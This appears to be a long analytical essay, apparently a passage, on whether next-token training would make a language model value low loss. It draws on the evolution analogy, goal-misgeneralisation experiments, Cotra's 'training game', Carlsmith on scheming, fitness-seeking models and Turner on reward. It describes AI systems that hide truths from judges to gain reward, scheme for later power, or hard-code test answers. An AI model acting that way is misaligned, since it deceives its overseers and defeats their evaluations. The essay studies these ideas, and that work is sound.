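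The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents these ideas in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), one of its examples is sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. Soares describes the general pattern on the Clearer Thinking podcast: the gap between what people pursued and what helped them was small in training, then grew large as technology improved.

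Sucralose has no clear counterpart for a predictor. People could invent new foods because they act on the world. A network that only outputs probabilities for the next token can't do anything similar until someone uses it to generate text or operate other software. The book's main AI examples also come from later stages of training. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* attributes chatbots' flattery to training that rewarded them for pleasing users, since "help the user" and "get the user's approval" fit the same data. This example illustrates well how two motives can fit one score, but that score is not next-token loss.

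### What predicting text can require

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human writing can demand much more than the writers could do, so a network trained on it need not be limited to their abilities. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer of the entry "8633, 89, 97" could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor is given the product first and has to factor it.

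Suppose each number is one token and the smaller prime always comes first. That prime must be one of the 24 primes below 93, because the product of two larger primes would be more than 8,633. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over those 24 would have a loss of ln 24, or about 3.18 nats, at that token. One that could factor the number would have a loss near zero. Training therefore rewards the ability to factor, which the writer never needed. Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. People make errors without trying, but a system that predicts which errors a particular person will make has to know a lot about that person.

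Yudkowsky's post is about how much skill prediction requires and makes no claim about goals. The link to goals comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who expect a network to plan internally where planning helps with its task. Yudkowsky also suggested, in an earlier list for MIRI, that a system able to predict human words extremely well might have to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". If so, a predictor could contain machinery that plans, and that machinery's aims need not include low loss.

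A predictor can contain a planner without the planner's aim governing what the predictor outputs. For example, to predict the next move in a chess game between strong players, a network might plan by searching ahead for moves that lead to checkmate. But if the text describes White as a beginner, the best move may be a poor forecast, and a network that always put most of its probability on the best move would have a high loss. Training would push the network to use the result of the search as evidence about what a player is likely to do.

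Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same distinction in another part of the book's supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They argue that a system does not have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say, or become friendly to predict friendly people. They are arguing against the hope that a network will pick up human kindness from human text, but the distinction applies equally to any other aim that a network models in the people it predicts, including harmful ones.

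Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers, which allow roughly 500 computing steps in sequence for each token. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspected that such a model was mostly an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structure, and they thought the models of 2025 were already less shallow. If they were right about the 2024 models, the squirrel's urge to bury nuts would be a closer comparison for them than human planning. But a pattern that helps produce a forecast may not amount to an urge for anything.

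*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes research at Anthropic on the internal machinery its model Claude uses to predict where a line of text will break. The network tracks its position in the line using spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating these curves. The post likens this to a person doing arithmetic, who is thinking about numbers even though evolution shaped their brain through survival and reproduction.

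The finding is what we would expect of a data-modelling predictor. But it concerns one narrow task in a model whose training went beyond prediction, and researchers could easily have missed a representation of the loss elsewhere in the network. One reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made the related objection that the post shows the training task is prediction, while its title claims the network itself is a predictor. If we cannot infer what a network is from its training task, as the analogy's defenders insist, then we also cannot infer from the task that the network contains planners with their own aims.

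### Experiments on learned proxies

The best-known experiments on training and goals are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on video games in which a program generated a different level each time, then changed one feature that had been the same in every training level. Goal misgeneralisation is their term for an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

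| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, ignoring the coin |
| Maze, first version | Cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze, second version | The target is a yellow line | The maze holds a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem |
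| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys, including useless ones |

In each case the reward was correct throughout training. CoinRun agents, for instance, received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the second maze, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Its training gave no evidence of whether colour or shape mattered, so we can call its choice a mistake only if we already know the trainers wanted lines.

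A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always on the right. When the coin's position varied, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, but even the baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent ran past coins that it could have collected.

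Langosco and colleagues also found two different proxies inside one agent, which they had trained with a single reward for collecting coins. The agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The actor favoured going right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it and kept moving right all 114 times that it reached the wall.

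To make "pursuing a goal" precise, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path, written *τ*. One treats the path as the work of an agent maximising some reward *R*. The other treats it as the output of a device, meaning a fixed way of responding with no goal. They averaged over many possible rewards and devices, so that, for example,

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*),

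where *η*(*R*) is the probability they gave to each reward in advance. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward in the test is low and the agent explanation gives the observed paths a higher probability than the device explanation does. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a negative log probability of 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, where a lower number means a better fit. For a policy that simply got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, so in CoinRun the case for a goal rests on watching what the agent does.

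When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, agents pursued the coin much more often in the test. Agents in the first maze needed more variety in training. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region of the top right corner, so heading for the corner itself did not always work, but agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

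*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects further examples. In one, an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent followed this partner too, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its past rewards as an input, which gave it enough information to notice the problem but did not make it pursue reward.

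### How far the experiments apply to a predictor

Nearly all of these agents were trained with reinforcement learning and had to steer towards something to do well. The experiments can therefore show which goal such an agent acquires, but not whether a predictor would acquire any goal. Langosco and colleagues also say that their results do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, the internal planning that Hubinger and colleagues describe. An agent could run to the right because of a simple learned response.

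Shah and colleagues define a goal even more loosely, as any task that a system's behaviour performs well, whether or not the system represents or desires it. This definition is easy to apply to a language model, but a case that meets it may provide little evidence about terminal values.

One of their examples did involve a language model without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns, but its first reply to a request to evaluate 6 + 2 was "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering.

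Gopher failed at the task the researchers had in mind when they wrote the prompt, but it was trained for low next-token loss, which is a different objective. After ten dialogues in which the computer always asked questions first, another question may have been a reasonable forecast, although the prompt's instructions to give the value once all the variables were known count against it. Either way, the example doesn't show whether a predictor values low loss.

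More recent work has stayed close to the original games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods on two cheese mazes and a version of keys and chests. One method tries to minimize an agent's worst shortfall from the best achievable score. Agents that did badly at the true goal tended to do well at a proxy they had never been rewarded for, which suggests that they had kept their skills and were using them for something else. *Institutional AI* (2026) still describes such studies as the most direct empirical evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously in trained systems.

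In one respect, the CoinRun results support the claim that training a predictor does not single out a desire for low loss. Variety in the levels helped agents learn the right goal when it separated the coin from the end of the level. For a predictor, the corresponding variety would separate low loss from accurate forecasting. Fixed text never does this, however many subjects it covers, so every training example is in this respect like a level with the coin on the right. The critics' case therefore gains nothing here from the fact that a large body of text is far more varied than CoinRun's levels.

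### A single case, and the missing probability

The most common complaint about the argument from evolution is that it relies on a single case. Billions of humans share one evolutionary history and a common set of inherited motives, so they do not count as separate tests. Other animals add little evidence, because none of them could have understood fitness well enough to want it.

We can roughly estimate how much one case should change our minds. Suppose we have no idea how often an outer process produces minds that do not value its objective, so we treat every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Observing one such case raises the expected frequency from 1/2 to 2/3. If we instead started at 10%, with about as much confidence as ten earlier cases would justify, it would rise only to 2/11, or about 18%. Both calculations assume that humans and predictors belong to the same class of cases,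 which is the point in dispute.

In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent differs from natural selection, for instance because it can pass more information into the system it shapes. He answered that readers who object this way give weight to cases in which no outer process produced general intelligence and neglect the only case in which one did, which we should take seriously even if it is our only relevant observation.

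The point that we have few examples to learn from is fair, but it depends on which examples count as relevant. One commenter on Soares's post asked whether raising a child is also a real example of intelligence developing. If it is, we have many more examples, and in those, learning within one lifetime shapes the mind. Language models have also become far more capable since Yudkowsky wrote his list in 2022, so researchers can now study the products of prediction training directly.

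Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ greatly. They point out in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the results of natural selection had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. They conclude that gradient descent will find different solutions and so is unlikely to produce human-like friendship or honesty. That conclusion is reasonable, but it makes the human case a weaker guide to everything else about a trained network, including whether the network will value its training objective.

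Even if nobody disputed the comparison, an existence proof does not show how often a mismatch happens, so any probability has to come from the theoretical argument. Training does not choose at random among the motives that fit the data, so we can't get a probability by counting them, even though a great many fit and only one is a desire for low loss. Shah and colleagues point out that the way a network is built and trained usually makes one outcome much more likely than another, and their account of goal misgeneralisation does not predict which.

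They also warn that many of their examples are little evidence of how common the problem is, because they designed the examples to show it. They would like researchers to estimate what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to the wrong goal when varied. To test a predictor, researchers would have to give the network a way to lower its loss, other than forecasting well, that it could recognise and use, and see whether it did.

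## Two opposite ways of rejecting the analogy

Critics of the evolution analogy reject it for opposite reasons. Some think a trained network is more likely to value its objective than humans are to value fitness, because an advanced AI could understand how its trainers score it, while ancestral humans knew nothing about natural selection. Others think that weight updates build useful computations and give no reason to expect a network to want a good score, whatever happened in human evolution. The first argument makes it more likely that a next-token predictor would value low loss, and the second that it would model its data without valuing low loss.

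Most of this debate concerns reinforcement learning, where the score is a reward. Several of the arguments change a lot when the score is next-token loss on fixed text.

### Why a network might aim at its score

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains a powerful model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then learns to imitate people using computers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, with people judging much of its work. By the end, Alex knows that it is a model in training and knows a lot about its judges.

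Those judges sometimes make mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have received more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. In such cases, a model that works out what the judges will reward, and does that, gets more reward than one that is always honest. Cotra calls this playing the training game, and argues that training pushes Alex towards it. After training, Alex might continue to maximise reward in its new surroundings. Cotra stresses that this would be a case of generalising well, since Alex would be doing what its training taught it to do.

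Cotra keeps part of the evolution analogy, though. She finds it very plausible that Alex would instead have a complicated set of motives, much as selection for fitness produced human desires for sex, companionship, money and prestige. Her argument about the training game concerns how Alex behaves in training, and she is much less committed to any view of what Alex wants for its own sake.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) separates the possible motives more carefully. Suppose trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins. The model might want coins, the reward itself, or, if every gold object in training was a coin, gold objects in general. Or it might want something unrelated and collect coins only because a good record will bring it power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. Carlsmith's best-known figure, about 25%, is the probability of scheming, not of wanting reward, in advanced,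 goal-directed models that understand their situation.

Carlsmith says most of the discussion also applies to a model trained to minimise next-token error. For a predictor, wanting coins corresponds to valuing accurate prediction, and wanting reward corresponds to valuing a low result from the loss calculation.

Carlsmith agrees that training for a score does not by itself make a model want the score, but thinks the possibility that a model will want it deserves special attention. This is because wanting reward leads to high-reward behaviour in almost every situation, while trainers can detect and penalise motives that can easily lead to low-reward behaviour. For example, they could put a curious model in a situation where it gets less reward if it follows its curiosity.

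Carlsmith also compares training with evolution directly, by imagining that human technology stopped advancing and natural selection continued for a vastly longer time, now that people understand it. The people who came to dominate might value fitness itself, or something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible. They might instead have long-term ambitions and raise large families to gain power for their values. Carlsmith has no clear prediction, but notes that the comparison would be closer if selection acted on whole brains that already contained the concept of fitness, which makes it easier to imagine humans valuing something quite close to fitness.

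### Motives that training strengthens

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a more general account. They treat a network as a collection of computations that gain or lose influence over its behaviour. A computation gains influence when the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. By this standard, three kinds of motive can do as well as possible:

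- A fitness-seeker wants whatever causes training to strengthen it, such as reward, or something closely tied to that.
- A schemer wants a later consequence, such as long-term power, and gets good scores in order to reach it.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversation, which together produce high-scoring behaviour.

In these terms, most humans are kludges, but Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason why an AI might not be. In an unfamiliar task, a patchwork of motives may not include a suitable one, even though the AI knows which action would score well. A computation that aims at the score will choose that action, and training will then strengthen that computation. They compare this with the way language models come to rely more on general patterns than on memorised passages. But if developers use only a few kinds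 of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen adds a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs extra machinery for pursuing a good score as a means to something else. If that machinery never affects what the network does in training, it may gradually disappear, leaving a network that pursues the score for its own sake.

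Finished models provide some evidence. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the bad behaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking. This is weak evidence about predictors, because these systems have been through reinforcement learning. The behaviour could also come from several motives. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test may want reward, or may only have learned that this works on tests. Mallen's follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns against treating such behaviour as proof of a desire for reward.

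Mallen also concedes there that the theory leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives, and that cultural evolution explains much of what humans want. These omissions matter less for a predictor during training, because only changes to its weights carry over from one document to the next.

### Replacing reward with next-token loss

The case for expecting networks to aim at their score has several steps, and not all of them work for a predictor.

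1. The network understands how it is trained. This could be true of a predictor if its training text explains next-token prediction.

2. Aiming at the score works better than doing what the trainers intended. This step fails. Cotra's Alex can gain by misleading its judges, but a predictor has no judges to mislead. The next token is already fixed, and no forecast has a lower expected loss than an accurate one.

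3. Training penalises motives that conflict with the score. This step holds. A network that gave happy endings extra probability because it liked them would have a higher loss on sad stories. However, training corrects a data-modelling predictor that overestimates happy endings in the same way, so the penalty does not favour a desire for low loss.

4. A desire for the score helps in unfamiliar situations. This step mostly fails. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an AI that knows which action would score well but lacks a motive to take it. A predictor that knows which probabilities would give the lowest expected loss already has its forecast. If its output ignores that forecast, training can connect the two without creating a desire.

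This leaves the weaker claim that if the network is going to want something, low loss is a reasonable candidate. A predictor might have the concept of next-token loss, and training would not penalise a desire for low loss that led to accurate forecasts. That condition matters because Carlsmith explicitly assumes that the AIs under discussion make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and Cotra likewise assumes that Alex is a capable planner.

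Mallen's distinction between wanting reward on a whole task and wanting it for a single action also looks different for a predictor. Reinforcement learning commonly strengthens an action according to its return, which is the total of the rewards from that point on:

*G*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γr*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a predictor, let *r*<sub>*t*</sub> be minus the loss on token *t*. Since the text is fixed, the probabilities that the network outputs for one token affect only that token's reward, and a worse forecast now can't make later tokens easier to predict. Maximizing the total reward therefore leads to the same probabilities as maximizing only the current token's reward.

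Carlsmith points out that training a transformer, the usual design for language models, also encourages computations that help predict later tokens. While reading a character's name, for example, a network might work out facts that it will need in the next sentence. This preparation improves the network's predictions but gives it no practice in changing the text it has to predict.

Redwood Research also finds it somewhat less plausible that a network would want a high return on each action when an action is a single token, because the network can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. It would not have to repeat all the reasoning every time, since training could store most of the results in its weights. But if a predictor already has stored rules for making good forecasts, a desire to make them would add little.

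The argument that training removes unused machinery also counts against a predictor that values low loss. If a network represents low loss as a goal but the goal never changes a forecast, then by Mallen's reasoning about schemers, training might remove the goal and keep the forecasting. So an argument that favours reward-seekers over schemers in reinforcement learning can, in next-token training, favour a predictor that wants nothing.

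### Why training might not create a desire for the score

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If trainers reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimiser would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward. This definition concerns the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

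In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to rewarded actions. An agent rewarded for picking up litter might develop a computation that moves its arm whenever it sees litter. Reward strengthens this computation, but the computation need not refer to reward. Tooby and Cosmides drew a similar distinction between what natural selection favours and what organisms try to do. Turner bases the distinction on how training works, so the argument does not depend on humans being a good guide to AI.

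We can see the same mechanics in next-token training. A network first gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The rate at which the loss *L* changes with a token's raw score *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is

∂*L*/∂*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the token's probability, and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. In the earlier example, "harbour" came next and had a probability of 0.25, so its rate is −0.75 and the update tries to raise its raw score. The rates for "port", "quay" and "dock" equal their probabilities of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.10, so the update tries to lower their raw scores, and "port" gets the largest push downwards.

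The loss in that example was 1.39 nats, but this number is not used to compute the update, and the network does not receive it as an input. Training strengthens whatever computations made "harbour" more likely. That supports Turner's account of what an update does, but it does not rule out a desire for low loss. If part of the network raised the probability of "harbour" because it was trying to lower the loss, the update would strengthen that part too.

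The main published reply concerns how widely Turner's claim applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a LessWrong question, reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, AlphaZero searches ahead for moves that it estimates will lead to a win, so its search is directed at the result that training rewards. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead with a model of the world.

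This reply is weak when applied to a predictor. Next-token training adjusts probabilities directly, and nobody builds in a search for outputs with low loss. A network might develop such a search by itself, as Hubinger and colleagues think possible, but showing that one has would require separate evidence.

Turner's definition also allows for one kind of predictor that values low loss. A network that wanted to give high probability to what comes next, and did not care whether a program calculated its loss, would resemble the agent that prefers the pizza. Turner's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a network wants the training program to compute a low number. Whether a predictor would value accurate prediction depends on whether valuing it would do anything that forecasting doesn't already do.

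### Predictors as simulators

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name janus, gives a different account of what next-token training produces by comparing a language model to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine how a scene develops, and the scene may contain people who want things, but the laws have no desires. Similarly, a predictor can continue a story about a thief who wants a diamond, but the desire belongs to the character. Janus calls the character a simulacrum and the model that produces it a simulator.

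In this picture, training favours a network that matches the process behind the text as closely as it can, and the loss measures how close the match is. A simulator representing an ambitious person would have no more reason to value low loss than one representing a lazy person, because in both cases the motives come from the text.

Anthropic has since adopted a related view of its own models. *Persona selection model* (2026) explains that accurate prediction can involve producing realistic conversations and stories about psychologically complicated people. It compares language models to authors or actors who can play a huge range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. This is mainly a theory of the assistant's behaviour. A relevant difference from the physics comparison is that an actor, unlike a law of physics, has reasons for acting.

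Yudkowsky's factoring example shows one limit of the simulator picture. A predictor that factors a number the writer produced by multiplication is not repeating the writer's steps, so some of its computation must be its own rather than any character's. That computation could still be ordinary inference, not driven by a desire for low loss.

The objection that we cannot infer a network's nature from its training task also applies to janus. Next-token training makes it natural to guess that the network is a simulator, and models' ability to play so many characters supports that guess. But a predictor that valued low loss would play the same characters on the same text, because that would give it low loss.

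### Whether counting goals tells us anything

Some arguments about AI motives start from the number of possible goals. A huge variety of goals would give a capable AI reason to scheme by performing well in training, while relatively few would make it perform well for other reasons. Carlsmith thinks some version of this counting argument underlies most of the case for expecting scheming. A similar argument would suggest that a predictor is unlikely to value low loss.

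Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new data, because far more of the functions that fit the training examples fail on new data than succeed. In practice, networks often do well on new data.

Counting possible outcomes can be badly misleading. Suppose a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs sees 20 new pictures. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, and only 211 of them get at least 18 pictures right. If all the sets were equally likely, the network would do this well about 0.02% of the time. A good image classifier does it routinely, because training and the network's design make some sets of answers far more likely than others.

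Carlsmith had already acknowledged that selection can overcome a large difference in numbers. Even if there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, 100 updates that each ruled out half of the remaining possibilities could make up the difference. Selection can do this only if training distinguishes between the goals, and no number of updates would separate a predictor that values low loss from one that models the data if both made the same forecasts.

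Mallen and Shlegeris still count the large number of possible scheming goals as a reason to expect scheming. One commenter on their post replied that a counting argument is invalid unless it accounts for which networks training tends to produce. That seems right, and it also limits what Belrose and Pope can establish. Their criticism removes one reason to think a predictor will have a strange goal of its own and one reason to think it will not value low loss, but it does not show which kind of predictor training produces.

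Mallen and Shlegeris suggest other influences that might decide between motives that score equally well. Training may favour simple motives that apply everywhere, or quick rules that avoid long chains of reasoning. A desire for low loss is simple to describe and applies to every token. But a predictor with that desire would still need all its forecasting machinery, so the whole network would not obviously be simpler. Reasoning about how to satisfy the desire could also make the network slower.

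### Four points in dispute

The two groups of critics disagree about how four features of next-token training would affect a predictor's values.

| Question | Answer that supports a loss-valuing predictor | Answer that supports a data-modelling predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What does feedback on every token do? | It corrects each proxy that departs from low loss, until the network values low loss itself. | It improves the forecasts directly, so a desire for low loss has nothing to add. |
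| Does it matter that the loss depends on the network's own outputs? | Yes. Low loss is closely tied to what the network computes, so it is easier to value than a distant result such as having descendants. | Yes. Under teacher forcing, a forecast cannot change the text that follows, so the network never learns to bring about low loss by acting. |
| Does a predictor have a second learning process, like learning during a human lifetime? | No. Training shapes the network directly, with no inner reward system to put proxies in place of the objective. | No. Without an inner reward system, the network has nothing like the process that gives humans their wants. |
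| What happens when the training text describes the objective? | The network gains a concept that ancestral humans lacked, and can come to value what the concept refers to. | The network uses the concept to predict text about training, and it remains one more piece of knowledge. |

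## Feedback on every token against one result per lifetime

Natural selection acts on a person's genes through one result, the person's effect on how many relatives and descendants carry those genes. A predictor's weights change in response to every token of its training text. Sparse feedback is probably one reason humans came to value proxies for fitness, so a predictor with far more feedback might end up with different values, or with none. How much the extra feedback matters depends on what it measures.

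### From one token to every weight

In the four-token example, where "harbour" came next, the gradient at the network's outputs was the predicted probabilities minus the actual result. For "port", "harbour", "quay" and "dock", in that order, it was

(0.5, −0.75, 0.15, 0.10).

A procedure called backpropagation extends this correction to the rest of the network by applying the chain rule of calculus, starting at the outputs. Suppose a unit in the last layer has an activity of 2, and weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 connect it to the raw scores of the four tokens. Each of those weights affects its token's score in proportion to the unit's activity, so their gradients are twice the output gradients, or (1.0, −1.5, 0.3, 0.2). The gradient for the unit's own activity is

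0.5 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.185.

This is positive, so the loss would have been lower if the unit had been slightly less active. The program then uses 0.185 to correct the weights that feed into the unit, and continues back to the first layer. By the end, every weight has its own correction, with a direction and a size.

Scoring each token separately only partly explains why this feedback is so detailed. Before each update, the program averages the loss over a large batch of tokens into a single number. It can still calculate how that number depends on each weight, because it has access to every step of the calculation that produced it.

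Natural selection has no such calculation to work back through. Suppose a variant makes up 10% of the copies of a gene in a population, and each copy of it leaves 1% more descendants than the alternative. In the next generation the variant makes up about 10.09% of copies. A successful parent's other genes benefit from the same children, whether or not those genes helped. Selection can favour the useful variant separately from those genes only because sex reshuffles genes, so that over many generations the variant appears in many different bodies.

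### Comparing information rates

Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple argument for a limit on how much selection can achieve in a generation. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has chosen one in eight, which amounts to three yes-or-no choices, or 3 bits. An addendum reports that a simulation of a sexually reproducing population failed to match the essay's result, and sexual reproduction does turn out to make a large difference.

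In 1999 the physicist David MacKay analysed how sex affects the amount of information a population gains through selection. His model has a genome of *G* genes, each with a better and a worse form, and an organism's fitness is the number of better forms it carries. Parents have more children than can survive, and the fittest survive. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. If sex reshuffles the genes, the population can gain about √*G* bits. With 10,000 genes, reshuffling produces children whose fitness differs by tens of genes, so keeping the fitter ones improves many genes at once.

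Two million years is 80,000 human generations at 25 years each. If selection added 1 bit per generation, it would have added 80,000 bits over that time, or 10 kilobytes, the size of about 1,700 words of plain text.

With sex, MacKay's model sets hardly any limit over 80,000 generations beyond the size of the genome. If *G* is 25,000, roughly the number of human protein-coding genes, √*G* is about 158, and multiplying by 80,000 generations gives 12.6 million bits. But 25,000 two-way choices can hold only 25,000 bits, so in the model the population would run out of improvements after a few hundred generations. Even if the whole genome of 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, were open to selection in this way, 80,000 generations would be about enough to fill it.

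The model's estimate is also on the high side, because it assumes that each gene adds the same amount to fitness whatever the other genes are. If genes' effects depend heavily on one another, the rate for any particular part of the body could be a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. The true figure for human evolution is therefore very uncertain. Hunger and sexual desire are far older than two million years, so selection had much longer to shape them.

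In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent. They ran 100,000 updates, each using 512 stretches of 1,024 tokens.

| | Human evolution over two million years | Training the 1.5-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | About 80,000 generations | 100,000 updates |
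| Basis of each step | Who reproduced, and how much | 524,288 token predictions |
| What each step changes | How common each gene variant is | Every weight, by its own amount |

The number of steps is similar, but the training run processed about 52 billion tokens, counting any repeats. This is a small model, and developers train the largest ones on trillions of tokens. If the network learned only a hundredth of a bit from each of the 52 billion tokens, it would learn about 520 million bits in total. That is about 6,500 times the estimate for human evolution without sex, but less than a tenth of what a genome could hold.

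We can infer little about goals from these totals. Most of what a network learns from text is about spelling, grammar and the subjects people write about, such as ships and chess. If a loss-valuing predictor and a data-modelling predictor make the same forecasts, their losses provide no information to distinguish them, however many tokens they process. Training might still make one more likely, but only because gradient descent finds it more easily or it takes fewer resources to maintain.

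### Selection as noisy gradient descent

The contrast between the two processes is less sharp than it first appears. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple form of artificial selection:

1. Add a small random number to every weight in a network.
2. Calculate the resulting change in the loss, Δ*U*.
3. Keep the mutated network with probability min(1, *e*<sup>−*β*Δ*U*</sup>), and otherwise go back to the original.
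4. Repeat.

An improvement always survives. A harmful mutation sometimes survives, but less often if it is more harmful or if *β*, the strictness of selection, is higher. Whitelam and colleagues proved that when the mutations are small, with a standard deviation of *σ*, the average change in the weights at each step is

−(*βσ*²/2) ∇*U*,

where ∇*U* is the gradient of the loss. This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2, although the procedure never computes a gradient. Individual runs also contain random noise.

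They checked the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve. With 90 weights, the average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the weights averaged over 100 runs were essentially the same as those produced by gradient descent. Single runs scattered around the average, and the match worsened as the mutations grew.

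The proof covers one network at a time, with no exchange between networks and no change to their structure. It is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural selection is one of these complicated cases because it involves sex and sometimes mutations with large effects. It also changes the genes that guide a brain's growth, not the strengths of the brain's connections.

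Within its limits, though, the result shows that a single score per step can, on average, move a network in the same direction as a full set of corrections for every weight. Having only one score therefore doesn't produce proxies by itself, which undermines any explanation of human values that relies on sparse feedback alone. If sparse feedback led to proxies in humans, it did so through noise, lack of time or the need for each person to learn within a lifetime.

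Theoretical computer science also links evolution to learning. Leslie Valiant proposed a model of evolvability to study which functions random mutation and selection can learn in a reasonable number of generations. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that these are exactly the functions a learner can find with correlational statistical queries. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states this result as two theorems, one for each direction. In a correlational statistical query, the learner chooses a function *φ* with values between −1 and 1. It receives an estimate of the average of *φ*(*x*)*f*(*x*), where *f* is the function it is trying to learn, but never sees an individual example.

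This is close to the information in a gradient. The text's real continuation enters "predicted minus actual" only through the second term. Averaged over many tokens, that term measures how the real continuations correlate with quantities inside the network.

Later work made the theory more favourable to evolution. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extended the equivalence to cases where the function that selection favours changes over time. Feldman (2010) described a large class of new evolutionary algorithms in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, and took them as evidence that evolvability is more versatile than researchers had reason to suspect.

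However, these theorems ignore differences in speed that matter in practice. They count a function as learnable if the effort grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, so two methods can count as equivalent even if one takes a billion times as long. They also cover only which functions a process can learn, and two predictors that compute the same function can still have different motives.

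### Language models trained by evolution strategies

Researchers can now measure the practical difference on language models. Evolution strategies are training methods that make *N* copies of a network, add random noise *ε*<sub>*n*</sub> to the weights of each copy, and give each copy a score *R*<sub>*n*</sub>. The program then moves the original weights *θ* towards the noise that scored well:

*θ* ← *θ* + (*α*/*N*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *R*<sub>*n*</sub>*ε*<sub>*n*</sub>,

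where *α* controls the size of the step. Each copy contributes only its score and its noise.

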